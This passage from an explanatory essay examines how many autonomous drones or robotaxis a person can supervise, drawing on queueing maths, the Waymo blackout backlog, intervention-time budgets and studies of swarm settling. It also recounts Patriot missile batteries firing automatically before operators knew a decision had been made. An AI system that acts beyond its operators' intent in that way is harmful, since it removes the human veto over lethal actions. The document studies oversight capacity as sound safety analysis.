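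If the hypothetical group's fan-out fell by the same percentages, it would drop from 41 to between 26 and 13, and 60 drones would need three to five people. Those percentages came from four drones and a very different task, so the loss would have to be measured on a real fleet before applying them to it.

Queueing theory gives a better estimate for the queueing part. Sixty drones asking every 20 minutes produce three requests a minute. Two people, at 30 seconds a request, can clear four, so each is busy 75% of the time. Suppose requests arrive at random and vary in length around the 30-second average. The standard formula for a queue with two servers then puts the chance that a new request finds both people busy at 64%, and

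mean wait = 0.64 / (4 − 3) minutes, or about 39 seconds.

On average, a drone therefore waits longer for help than the help takes. About 9% of requests, or 16 an hour, wait more than two minutes. These figures assume that requests keep coming at three a minute, however many drones are already waiting. If waiting drones make no new requests, the mean wait falls to about 26 seconds.

The calculation also assumes that the two supervisors share one queue. If each took 30 drones of her own, the mean wait would rise to 90 seconds, because one could sit idle while the other had a line of requests. Sharing has a disadvantage that the calculation leaves out. A supervisor who takes whichever request comes next may need longer than 30 seconds to understand it, because she hasn't followed the same 30 drones all morning and learned their part of the fire.

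Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The two wildfire supervisors are above that level. In *Modeling Workload Impact*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that busier operators also managed their attention less efficiently, which kept vehicles waiting beyond their time in the queue. Keeping everyone below 70% takes 1.5 / 0.7, or 2.1 people, which in practice means three. With three, the mean wait in the queue drops to about five seconds and each person is busy half the time. Adding many more people creates another problem, because people lose track of a situation when they are bored as well as when they are overloaded.

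### One commander and a hundred robots

All this suggests a limit of a few dozen drones per person. Yet in November 2021, single commanders directed swarms of around a hundred robots through a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The exercise was the last in OFFSET, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured how hard the work was for the two commanders of one team, who mostly took turns.

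The swarm included small drones and ground robots, some real and some simulated. The robots coordinated, but their behaviour was scripted. A commander in a virtual-reality headset chose tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building, rather than steering the robots. Software usually picked suitable robots nearby, which then planned their own routes. On one morning, the opening plan had eight tactics for 91 real robots. Fan-out per robot describes such a system poorly, because the commander dealt with tactics, and there were far fewer tactics than robots.

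A program estimated each commander's workload every five seconds, using data from chest straps, microphones and a noise meter. Over 12 shifts it produced 12,181 usable estimates and classed 377 of them as overload. The paper reports this as 3.2%, although 377 out of 12,181 is 3.1%. Its abstract says the commanders crossed the overload threshold "frequently", which seems inconsistent with such a low percentage.

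Both descriptions fit the data. The 377 overload estimates add up to only about half an hour out of some 17 hours, but they were scattered over eight of the 12 shifts, mostly as short spikes, so the commanders crossed the threshold often. During 35 minutes on 16 November, when distinguished visitors were watching and the team was trying to keep as many robots moving as possible, 16.2% of the estimates were overloads, compared with 3.2% overall. A staffing plan based on the overall rate would have been wrong for that period, when the commander had the most to do.

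The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and came the following day, when the radio network was failing and the team was restarting its software with just 30 simulated robots. One commander later described feeling "red lined" when the automatic allocation could not be trusted and each robot had to be picked by hand. The commander also recalled issuing orders while the position data was at least half a minute old. Workload in this swarm seems to have tracked technical problems more closely than the number of robots.

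Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with a plain yes, but they tested only two people, who had helped build the system and had been on the project for four years. Other staff supported them by watching for hazards, changing batteries and running the computers. The workload estimates are also partly guesswork, because the headset left no room for an eye tracker and the researchers estimated visual workload with a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. A commander's workload can also stay normal while problems go unnoticed, and unnoticed problems were the main source of delay for Cummings and Mitchell's operators.

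For the wildfire group, the exercise makes it plausible that one trained person could send 60 drones where they are needed if she commands them in groups. It gives no reason to think she could also answer three requests a minute from individual drones.

### When the group changes size

The group will not stay at 60, because drones fail, fly home to recharge or join from another crew. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect the person watching. In two online studies, 34 members of the public (16 in one and 18 in the other) watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flocking across a map by scripted rules. One drone vanished partway through each clip. Participants reported its colour, which showed how well they were keeping track, and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

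In the first study, the swarm had 4 to 20 drones and changed by two, or not at all, from one clip to the next. The change barely affected accuracy, but it did affect workload. People who had just moved up to a given size rated it as no harder, and often easier, than people who had stayed at that size. Those who had just moved down to it rated it as equally hard or harder, an effect Hunt and colleagues call workload residue because the strain of the larger swarm carries over into the smaller one.

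The second study used 8 to 24 drones, with changes of 4 to 16. Changes of four gave a similar pattern for workload, though it was weaker for decreases. With changes of eight or more, the workload pattern disappeared and accuracy began to change, falling after a large increase and improving after a large decrease. The researchers think that a big jump startles people into a kind of mental reset.

After a sudden large increase in drones, people did worse than those used to the same number but did not rate their workload as higher, so a shift scheduler who asks a supervisor whether she is coping might not discover the problem. The effects were modest, though, and a seven-second clip is very different from a four-hour shift. Software would also normally flag a missing drone. The study gives some support for handing drones over a few at a time where the fire allows it, and for expecting a supervisor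 to need time to recover after her group shrinks.

### Why averages fail when drones ask together

The queue calculation assumed that the drones request help independently of one another. Suppose instead that smoke covers half the hypothetical group, and 30 drones lose sight of the ground within a few seconds. All 30 request help, in addition to the usual three requests a minute.

Two supervisors answer four requests a minute while three new ones arrive, so the backlog of 30 shrinks by one a minute and takes half an hour to clear. If drones already in the queue send no new requests, it takes about 18 minutes. The last of the original 30 waits over seven minutes for an answer, as does any other drone that sends a request just after them, whatever its problem.

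More staff help far more with the backlog than the average wait would suggest:

| People on shift | Time each is busy | Mean wait, ordinary requests | Time to clear 30 extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 39 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 50% | 5 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 38% | 1 second | 6 minutes |
| 5 | 30% | Under 1 second | 4 minutes |

Ordinary requests alone would not justify paying for a fourth person, and neither would the daily totals. The group makes about 1,800 ordinary requests in a ten-hour day, and 30 more raise the total by less than 2%.

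Drones in a group like this one are especially likely to request help at the same time. They fly over the same fire, use the same radio network and carry the same learned policy, so if one drone can't interpret a scene, any other drone that sees it probably can't either. Adding more drones of the same kind increases the number that will need help at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's hundreds of robotaxis there did not coordinate, but they all ran the same largely learned software and met the same problem that afternoon.

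The cars were supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and mostly they did. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had set up these checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

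Accounts of how many cars stalled differ. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled" in its summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported that officials at the hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Both figures almost certainly count stoppages rather than cars. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, put the company's fleet in the whole Bay Area at more than 800, so many cars must have stalled more than once. Dividing 1,600 stoppages by 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because a car could stall for two minutes and then cross successfully.

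According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and first responders moved at least two of them. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout.

The backlog also slowed the company's hotline for first responders, which officials needed to report these problems, and in one case the city waited almost an hour for a response. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo paused the service that evening, had the cars pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. The service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

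Accounts of the cause differ. Waymo blames the spike in requests. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, and describes the 63 cases as cars stopped in intersections waiting for human commands. Both may have happened. More staff would help with a spike in requests, but they couldn't respond to cars that had lost their connection.

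A rough calculation suggests that the total workload was not the problem. Suppose that all 7,000 crossings had needed a minute of someone's attention, though surely fewer did. Seventy people, about the number Waymo later said it had on duty worldwide, could have handled them all in 100 minutes. But the requests came in a rush, and those workers had other cities to look after. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that if a company also sorts and assigns requests badly, delays can spiral beyond what the staff shortage would cause. He had noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, answering one car's request is useless until someone moves the car in front, and a system that treats every car as a separate case cannot work out which one to move first.

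Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 paper on waiting times, said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure there is a backup for catastrophic failures.

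Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of questions by sending the fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. At the hearing it also described more training for hotline staff and a triage system for problems. The update should shrink the next spike during a power cut, but it lets the software make a decision that a person used to check. It also addresses only power cuts, and something else may cause the next event that stops many cars at once.

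On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio park, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Two weeks later, the mayor was asking for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies, according to the station's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

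Waymo paused its service in six southern cities in May after cars drove into floodwater, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). On 18 November, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that the company had reduced its fleet beforehand, but the mayor still counted at least five stuck cars. One passenger's car sat at a flooded junction through half an hour of failed attempts before remote staff got it into the right-hand lane. Waymo stopped the service at about 11 that morning.

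When forecasters predicted more storms the following week, the company shut down pre-emptively at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, after several days of talks with the city, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Five stuck cars is a much better result than 1,600 stoppages, but the two events differ too much to show that the company's staffing had improved. The clearer change is in timing, since the company paused service hours into the crisis in December but ahead of the storms in late November. Pausing in advance works for storms because they are forecast, but it would not work for a substation fire.

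### What the published ratios mean

In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked autonomous-vehicle companies about their remote staff. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Waymo answered that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The US staff include a special team that handles collisions, contact with police and towing.

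That comes to about 43 cars per agent. This ratio is not comparable to the invented fan-out of 41, because these agents answer requests and do not supervise the cars. None of the seven companies that replied to Markey disclosed how often remote staff help their vehicles. Without that figure and the length of each interaction, outsiders cannot calculate how busy the agents are on a normal day, let alone in a blackout. At the March hearing, supervisors asked when Waymo would add enough capacity to respond faster, and the company declined to say.

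Drone operators may supervise far fewer agents each. The manufacturer Skydio reports in its sponsored content *The BVLOS revolution continues* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight") that in September 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let one Las Vegas police pilot oversee up to four Skydio drones. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026, and 12 more agencies followed once the FAA had set up a quicker process. The drones navigate for themselves but mostly fly separate tasks, such as one relieving another whose battery is low. Skydio says applicants have to explain how a pilot can supervise several aircraft without reducing safety, and it offers its own autonomy software as the answer.

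At the other extreme, Chinese state television has shown one person apparently controlling an entire drone swarm with a system called Atlas. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, its command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96 drones, which share information and keep formation by themselves. Everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and state-affiliated experts, and no independent source has verified it. Even if the number is right, the broadcast did not establish how many problems the operator could handle before falling behind.

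| Ratio | Kind of system | What the person does | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 drones per pilot | Autonomous, mostly on separate flights | Supervises each flight and can take control | FAA permission, as reported by the manufacturer, Skydio |
| About 43 cars per agent | Largely learned, not coordinating | Answers cars' requests | Company statement, reported by Axios |
| Up to 96 drones per command vehicle | Coordinating; how they learned or were programmed is unclear | Directs the swarm | Chinese state media claim, relayed by SlashGear |
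| About 100 robots per commander | Scripted, coordinating, partly simulated | Assigns tactics to groups | Field study by Adams and colleagues |

The ratios rise as the person's job becomes less detailed. A pilot may have to take over any one of four aircraft, whereas a commander can send 20 robots to a building and accept that some will get stuck. The figure of a hundred doesn't justify a fire service's use of a single supervisor if she is expected to rescue individual drones as a pilot would, because that figure comes from a less detailed job.

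None of the four is a measurement of people supervising a coordinating group of agents with learned behaviour. To find the limit for such a group, an operator has to start with a few agents, measure the requests and the waits, and add more agents only while the waits stay acceptable.

### Staffing for the worst half hour

The blackout and the invented smoke plume both suggest planning from the peak backwards. The team lists events that could make many drones ask at once, such as smoke, a wind shift or a lost radio mast, and estimates how many requests each would produce. It then decides how quickly the supervisors must clear them. The number of people needed is

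interaction time × (ordinary requests per minute + extra requests / minutes allowed).

If the invented group receives 30 extra requests and has ten minutes to clear them, it needs 0.5 × (3 + 30/10), or three people. With only five minutes, the result is 4.5, so it needs five people. The time allowed should be based on the most urgent request in the batch, not the average one, because a drone about to lose its battery cannot wait. Reserve staff count towards the total only if they can start in time, so someone who needs 15 minutes to reach a console does not count when the backlog must be cleared in ten.

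Few organisations will pay five people to be busy 30% of the time. They can reduce the peak in requests instead, and the cheapest way is often to combine them. If 30 drones have lost sight of the ground in the same smoke, a supervisor can answer one question about the smoke, which takes her perhaps a minute, instead of 30 about individual drones. But a mistake then also applies to all 30. The remote worker's wrong "No" in Austin released one car past a school bus, and the same answer to a combined request would have released every car in the batch. Software should therefore group only requests that share a cause, and a second person should check combined requests.

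Among requests that remain separate, the one with the least time left should go first, and a request from a drone that is blocking others should go ahead of requests from the drones it blocks. Fairness between drones doesn't matter, so there is no need to handle requests in order of arrival.

The fire service's plan also needs to say when to stop launching drones and when to recall them. Supervisors could halt new launches when ten requests are waiting and start bringing drones home when 20 are. The fire service should set these limits before the flight, because people in the middle of a backlog tend to believe they are about to catch up. Recalling drones early, while most are still flying normally, is also easier than stopping all 60 at once, which has its own dangers.

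Finally, at least one person should watch the whole group instead of handling queued requests, because no drone would have sent a request about the closed corridor. The same person can staff the telephone line to the helicopter base and the ground crews, so that callers don't have to wait for an answer as San Francisco's officials did.

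## Working out whether a person can intervene in time

A supervisor with an empty queue and a clear view of the group can still be too slow. Her veto is only worth something if she can notice a problem, work out what it is, choose a response and get the group to obey before the harm happens. The team can check this with a sum, which it has to do separately for each kind of problem:

delay to the console + notice + understand + decide and send + delay to the group + settle < intervention window.

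The last term on the left, the settling time, is the easiest to forget. It runs until the whole group is doing what the supervisor asked. The group doesn't change course the moment a command arrives, because each drone reacts both to the command and to what its neighbours are doing.

For the invented wildfire group, suppose that the times are these:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The drones' data reaches the console | 0.25 |
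| The supervisor notices that something is wrong | 3 |
| She understands what is happening | 5 |
| She decides what to do and sends a command | 2 |
| The command reaches the drones | 0.25 |
| The group settles into the new behaviour | 4 |
| Total | 14.5 |

### Two drones and a drifting group

Two of the invented drones are flying straight at each other at 12 metres a second each, so the gap closes at 24 metres a second. The first sign of trouble comes when they are 120 metres apart, which leaves 120 / 24 = 5 seconds before they collide. The supervisor needs 14.5 seconds to intervene, and the collision happens less than two seconds after she starts working out what she is looking at.

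Training the operator wouldn't help, because the two link delays and the settling time take 4.5 of the five seconds available, which leaves her half a second to notice, understand and decide. She would need a warning when the drones were still 348 metres apart. Without one, software on the drones has to handle the case, such as a shield that replaces a dangerous move with a safe one.

Now suppose the whole group is drifting at 5 metres a second towards an area closed to drones, 600 metres away. The window is 600 / 5 = 120 seconds, so the same 14.5 seconds leave 105.5 seconds to spare. The group travels 72.5 metres before it has turned, which is well short of the boundary, so this case can be left to a person.

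In both cases the window ends when the harm occurs, so the settling time reduces the time the supervisor has to act. A team could instead end the window at the last moment a command can arrive and still help, and leave the settling time out of the sum. Either method works if the team counts the settling time exactly once.

Relying on the supervisor to stop the drifting group is safe only if she notices the drift within a few seconds. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, unnoticed problems lasted on average more than twice as long as the 120 seconds available here. A supervisor who is busy with individual requests could easily miss a slow drift of the whole group, because no single drone is doing anything odd. So the team needs an alarm on the group's position that sounds early enough for her to act. An alarm 50 metres from the boundary would leave ten seconds, and she would again be too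 late.

Average times are also the wrong ones to add up, because if the total averages 14.5 seconds and the window is 15, the supervisor will be late in a large share of cases. It is better to add up times she almost always beats, even at the end of a shift, and check whether the total still fits within the window.

### Link delays and takeover times

Engineers tend to worry about the radio link, partly because it is easy to measure. The best public figures come from robotaxis, which rely largely on learned software but do not coordinate with each other. Seven companies answered questions for the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and most gave the average time for a message to travel one way between a car and a remote worker. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds and Nuro 200. Waymo reported 150 for its workers in the United States and 250 for those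 overseas. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from car to worker and 80 from worker to car. The worst cases reported were 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

Markey's office treats the spread as a safety problem, since each company has in effect set its own limit. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that neither research nor any federal standard has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. A remote driver has to correct the car continuously, and every correction arrives late. A remote assistant only answers a question, so a third of a second matters less unless the scene is changing quickly. Several companies also said that their cars are designed to enter a fallback state, typically by pulling over, if they can't reach a remote worker in time.

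The invented group's delay of a quarter of a second each way matches Waymo's overseas figure. The two delays together make up about 3% of the 14.5 seconds, and if both rose to May Mobility's worst case, the total would be 15 seconds. A display that made the problem obvious might save several seconds, compared with half a second from eliminating the delay.

People's own delays are much longer and vary more. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) cites a figure of up to seven seconds just to return to a task after an interruption. Better data comes from drivers taking over from a car's automation. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for people who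 had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for people who had been reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds.

People may also need time to regain full control after they take over. *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before their steering settled down. These drivers had only one car and one road to understand, and they knew how a car responds to steering. A supervisor of 60 drones has to work out a pattern that may have no name, so allowing five seconds for understanding is probably optimistic. If understanding took as long as the slowest driver's takeover, the invented total would rise to about 35 seconds. The supervisor could still manage the drifting group, but would be too late for plenty of problems that allow only half a minute.

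Over an ordinary working connection, most of the delay is the time a person takes to find out what is happening. In some conditions, the link causes most of the delay. Radio under water or behind a mountain can add many seconds, and if the link fails completely, nobody can intervene remotely. This was the case for any Waymo car that lost the mobile network in the San Francisco blackout.

### The Patriot shootdowns

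The sum includes the time a person needs to understand what is happening, but understanding also requires evidence. In two shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people had some time but the wrong evidence. Both involved Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system. Engineers had written the rules its software used to classify aircraft and missiles, so it was not a learned system, and its batteries were linked launchers and radars rather than a swarm. In one mode, a person had to order each launch, and in another, the system fired unless a person stopped it.

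On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The aircraft's transponder did not respond to the battery's query. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators had poor information about what else was in the air.

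The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, four times what the wildfire supervisor needs. But nearly everything the crew knew about the target came from the system whose classifications they were supposed to check, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust it. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had held their fire. Waiting would have given them the evidence they lacked, but it was also risky, because a real missile would have destroyed the radar and perhaps killed its operators.

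On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. As Paul Scharre tells it in *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready so that the crew could respond if necessary. The system was in its automatic mode, and it fired as soon as the launchers became available. The people involved thought that a decision still lay ahead of them. (In a third case, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but nobody was hurt.)

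Missy Cummings wrote in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto a launch, and that their displays were confusing and often wrong. Ten seconds would be too short for the hypothetical supervisor, who needs 10.5 seconds even without the four seconds of settling. The Patriot crew on 23 March had a minute, which would be enough by the same calculation, but they still shot down a friendly aircraft.

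A US Defense Science Board panel reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic, that operators had learned to trust the software, and that this design suited heavy missile attacks. In the war, however, Patriot engaged ballistic missiles only nine times, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. With so many flights, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to produce a false target eventually. A crew with little time and no independent information had little chance of recognising it.

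For the wildfire group, this means the five-second figure for understanding should come from trials in which the display is sometimes wrong. The supervisor also needs at least one source of information that bypasses the drones' software, such as the helicopter pilot on the radio.

### Why it can help to wait

A faster supervisor isn't always better with a coordinating group, because the time the group needs to settle depends on what it was doing when the command arrived. A swarm can therefore do better if the person waits before giving it a new command, a property researchers call neglect benevolence. The name is a play on "neglect tolerance", the idea behind neglect time, in which a robot's performance declines steadily while nobody attends to it.

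*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) looked for the effect in 40 simulated robots that coordinated by scripted rules. Twenty-one people steered the robots around a square 100 metres wide to find 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was nearly useless.

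When a participant sent a new heading, each robot misread it slightly, as real robots with imperfect compasses would. Every two seconds, each robot then replaced its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours'. After enough rounds, robots that could sense one another were all moving the same way. If the participant sent a second command before then, it introduced new errors into every robot's heading and the averaging had to start again. Participants could also switch on a rule that kept the robots between 1.5 and 3 metres apart, but if they did so too soon, the robots' movements to adjust their spacing made their estimates of their neighbours' headings less accurate.

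Each person did the task three times, once with no delay, once with a ten-second delay each way, and once with the same delay plus a display that predicted where each robot would be when the next command took effect.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, on average | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Commands sent, on average | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

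The delay made people wait to see what a command had done, so they sent fewer commands and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues read this as evidence of neglect benevolence, but the evidence is indirect because the better-connected swarm in the delay condition found fewer targets. The experiment shows that frequent commands break up this kind of swarm, but not that people who waited longer did the task better. Participants who followed quite different strategies found similar numbers of targets. The effect of the prediction is perhaps more useful to a designer, since it brought the number of targets found back to a level not significantly different from that with no delay, although the link was as slow as before.

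### Computing the best moment

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defines neglect benevolence mathematically. The definition starts with a swarm whose equations of motion are known, a measure of performance such as the time to reach a goal, and one command that a person wants to give. The swarm exhibits neglect benevolence if there is at least one state in which giving the command at once leads to a worse result than giving it later.

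To find the best moment, suppose that the command arrives at time t. By then the swarm has been following its old orders and has reached some state x(t). From that state it needs a time C(x(t)) to settle at the new goal. The total is

t + C(x(t)),

and the best moment is the t that makes this total smallest. A program has to work out where the swarm will be at each future moment and how long it would take to settle from there.

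A made-up example with one variable, altitude, shows why waiting can be the better choice. Some drones are descending from 120 metres to 20 metres under a scripted rule that sets their speed, in metres per second, to a tenth of the remaining distance in metres. A drone that is d metres from its target altitude therefore takes 10 × ln(d) seconds to come within one metre of it. The supervisor now wants the drones at 40 metres instead.

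If she sends the command at once, the drones have 80 metres to go and slow down as they approach, so they need 10 × ln(80), or about 44 seconds, to get within a metre of her goal. If she lets them keep diving towards 20 metres, they get that close in about 16 seconds, at a height of 41 metres, because the old command moves them towards her goal faster than the new one would. If she waits 30 seconds, they have dropped to 25 metres and must climb back, for a total of 57 seconds.

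With a real group, the program has to do this for every robot's position at once, and the result is a compromise because no single moment suits them all. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016), a talk by one of Nagavalli's co-authors, gives an example in which robots change formation in a room. The best time for the command was 20.6 seconds, and a command at 10.0 seconds came too early. In another example, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them reached it when the command was delayed. Some deadlines could be met only by delaying the command. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Thome, 2014), a student project, repeated the demonstration with a few real wheeled robots.

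People can learn some of this timing through practice. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, had participants decide when to tell a scripted swarm to change shape and compared their timing with the computed optimum. Participants learned to get close to the optimum, and did better when the display showed the quantities on which the robots were converging.

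The settling time in the intervention-time condition is therefore not always four seconds. The supervisor of the drifting group has more than 100 seconds to act, so she could wait 20 seconds before sending a command if the group would then turn together instead of breaking up. She can't wait like this with the two drones on a collision course. Neglect benevolence is a reason to time a change of goal well, but not to delay an emergency stop until the group looks orderly.

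### When nobody knows how long the group takes to settle

All of these results depend on knowing the swarm's equations. According to Sycara, the proof covers stable linear time-invariant systems. In such a system, like the descending drones, doubling the distance from the goal doubles the speed of correction, the correction rule never changes, and the system always settles. A group with a learned policy generally has none of these properties, and nobody can write down C(x) for it. It may never settle after some commands, for instance because two halves of the group could keep reacting to each other.

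Even scripted swarms quickly get too complicated. A summary of Nagavalli's later doctoral thesis, published by Carnegie Mellon University, describes a method for choosing which behaviours a swarm should run, in what order and for how long. The method could calculate the durations only for consensus-based behaviours, in which each robot repeatedly averages its state with its neighbours' states. For general behaviours, someone had to supply the durations.

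Hussein and colleagues suggest estimating from outside whether a swarm is ready for another command, using the time since the last one, how well the swarm is holding together and how accurately it is following its heading. A team could record all three for a learned group, but the suggestion comes from experiments like Walker's, where a compact swarm with a steady heading had finished responding. A learned group could be compact and steady because it is in the middle of a manoeuvre that its engineers don't recognise, as in the invented example, where the drones that closed the helicopter corridor were in an orderly row.

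The remaining option is to measure the settling time. Suppose that engineers send the invented group the same turn command at 1,000 different moments in simulated flights. In 950 of them, the group settles within four seconds. In the other 50, it takes up to 40 seconds because the command arrives while the drones are dividing to pass a column of smoke. Allowing 40 seconds for settling instead of four raises the supervisor's total from 14.5 to 50.5 seconds, which still lets her turn the drifting group in time. If a problem had a window of 30 seconds, engineers using the four-second figure would conclude that she could intervene in time, but she would sometimes fail when the drones were near smoke.

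Such a measurement holds only for the policy and the group that produced it. Retraining can change it, and so can the size of the group, which affected how Mahran and colleagues' quadcopters settled. The simulator may also model the wind or the radio inaccurately. If the drones never received commands in mid-manoeuvre during training, such a command puts them in a new situation just when the supervisor most needs a predictable response. It would be sensible to include commands at awkward moments in the training as well as in the tests.

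More control does not reliably make up for this ignorance. *Controlling the Swarm* (Yu, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a scripted swarm with a few steerable leaders and delayed messages. In simulation, leaders that steered only some of the time could do better than leaders that steered continuously. The effect of adding leaders or delay also rose and fell instead of moving in one direction. The paper is preliminary and its results are simulated, but they count against the idea that a supervisor can keep a group safe by sending it more commands.

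### How novices and experts choose their moment

If a computer can't determine when a person should step in, the supervisor must judge, and experience seems to change that judgement. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) classed 27 people as novices (11), intermediates (11) or experienced operators (five). Each person watched one simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. Because the robot worked alone, the study is relevant to people's timing but not to how swarms respond.

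All participants saw the same recorded run, in which the robot was bound to get stuck or go wrong at some point. Each participant could intervene once per tunnel system by placing a marker for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnels the robot would have explored after that.

Novices stepped in earlier than the others. They reacted to obvious signs such as the robot stopping near a wall, while people with more experience gave it time to free itself. One experienced operator thought afterwards that the robot might have recovered without help if given more time. The robot explored more with help from experienced and intermediate participants than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one of the four tunnel systems, the robot did better alone than with help.

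Confidence would be a poor guide for choosing supervisors, because novices and experienced operators rated theirs about the same. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence at 7.0, experienced operators at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2, although eight people's ratings were missing.

This finding calls for caution, partly because the study had only five experienced operators. The statistical analysis also appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. More importantly, a robot stuck in a simulated tunnel loses only time, so waiting did little harm. The patient expert and the hasty novice would both be too late to stop the two drones from colliding.

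The experts were also patient because they knew how this robot tends to recover. Nobody knows this about a newly trained group, and an expert on the previous policy may have habits that no longer fit. Before supervisors oversee a real flight, a fire service could let them watch many simulated flights of the new policy, including some where the group recovers without help.

A mistaken command does more damage when the group responds to it strongly. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated a scripted swarm that chose among sites the way honeybees choose a nest. The operator was a simple program that had the location of the best site but no information about the traps around it, and it kept pushing in the same direction. When its signals could only attract robots already exploring nearby, the traps destroyed at most 21% of the swarm.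 When the signals could also send robots out from the base, at least 80% were lost. A person might have noticed the losses and stopped. Still, if a supervisor skips the five seconds of understanding in order to act in time, a responsive group will not resist her mistakes.

### Making the window longer

If a person needs more time to intervene than is available, a team can reduce the time needed or increase the time available. Slowing the drones is often the simplest way to gain time. If the hypothetical group drifted at 2.5 metres a second instead of 5, the supervisor would have four minutes before it reached the closed area. Halving the speeds of the two drones on a collision course would give her ten seconds, which is still not enough. Their closing speed would have to fall from 24 to about 8 metres a second for her to intervene reliably, and a survey at that pace might be too slow to be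 useful over a moving fire.

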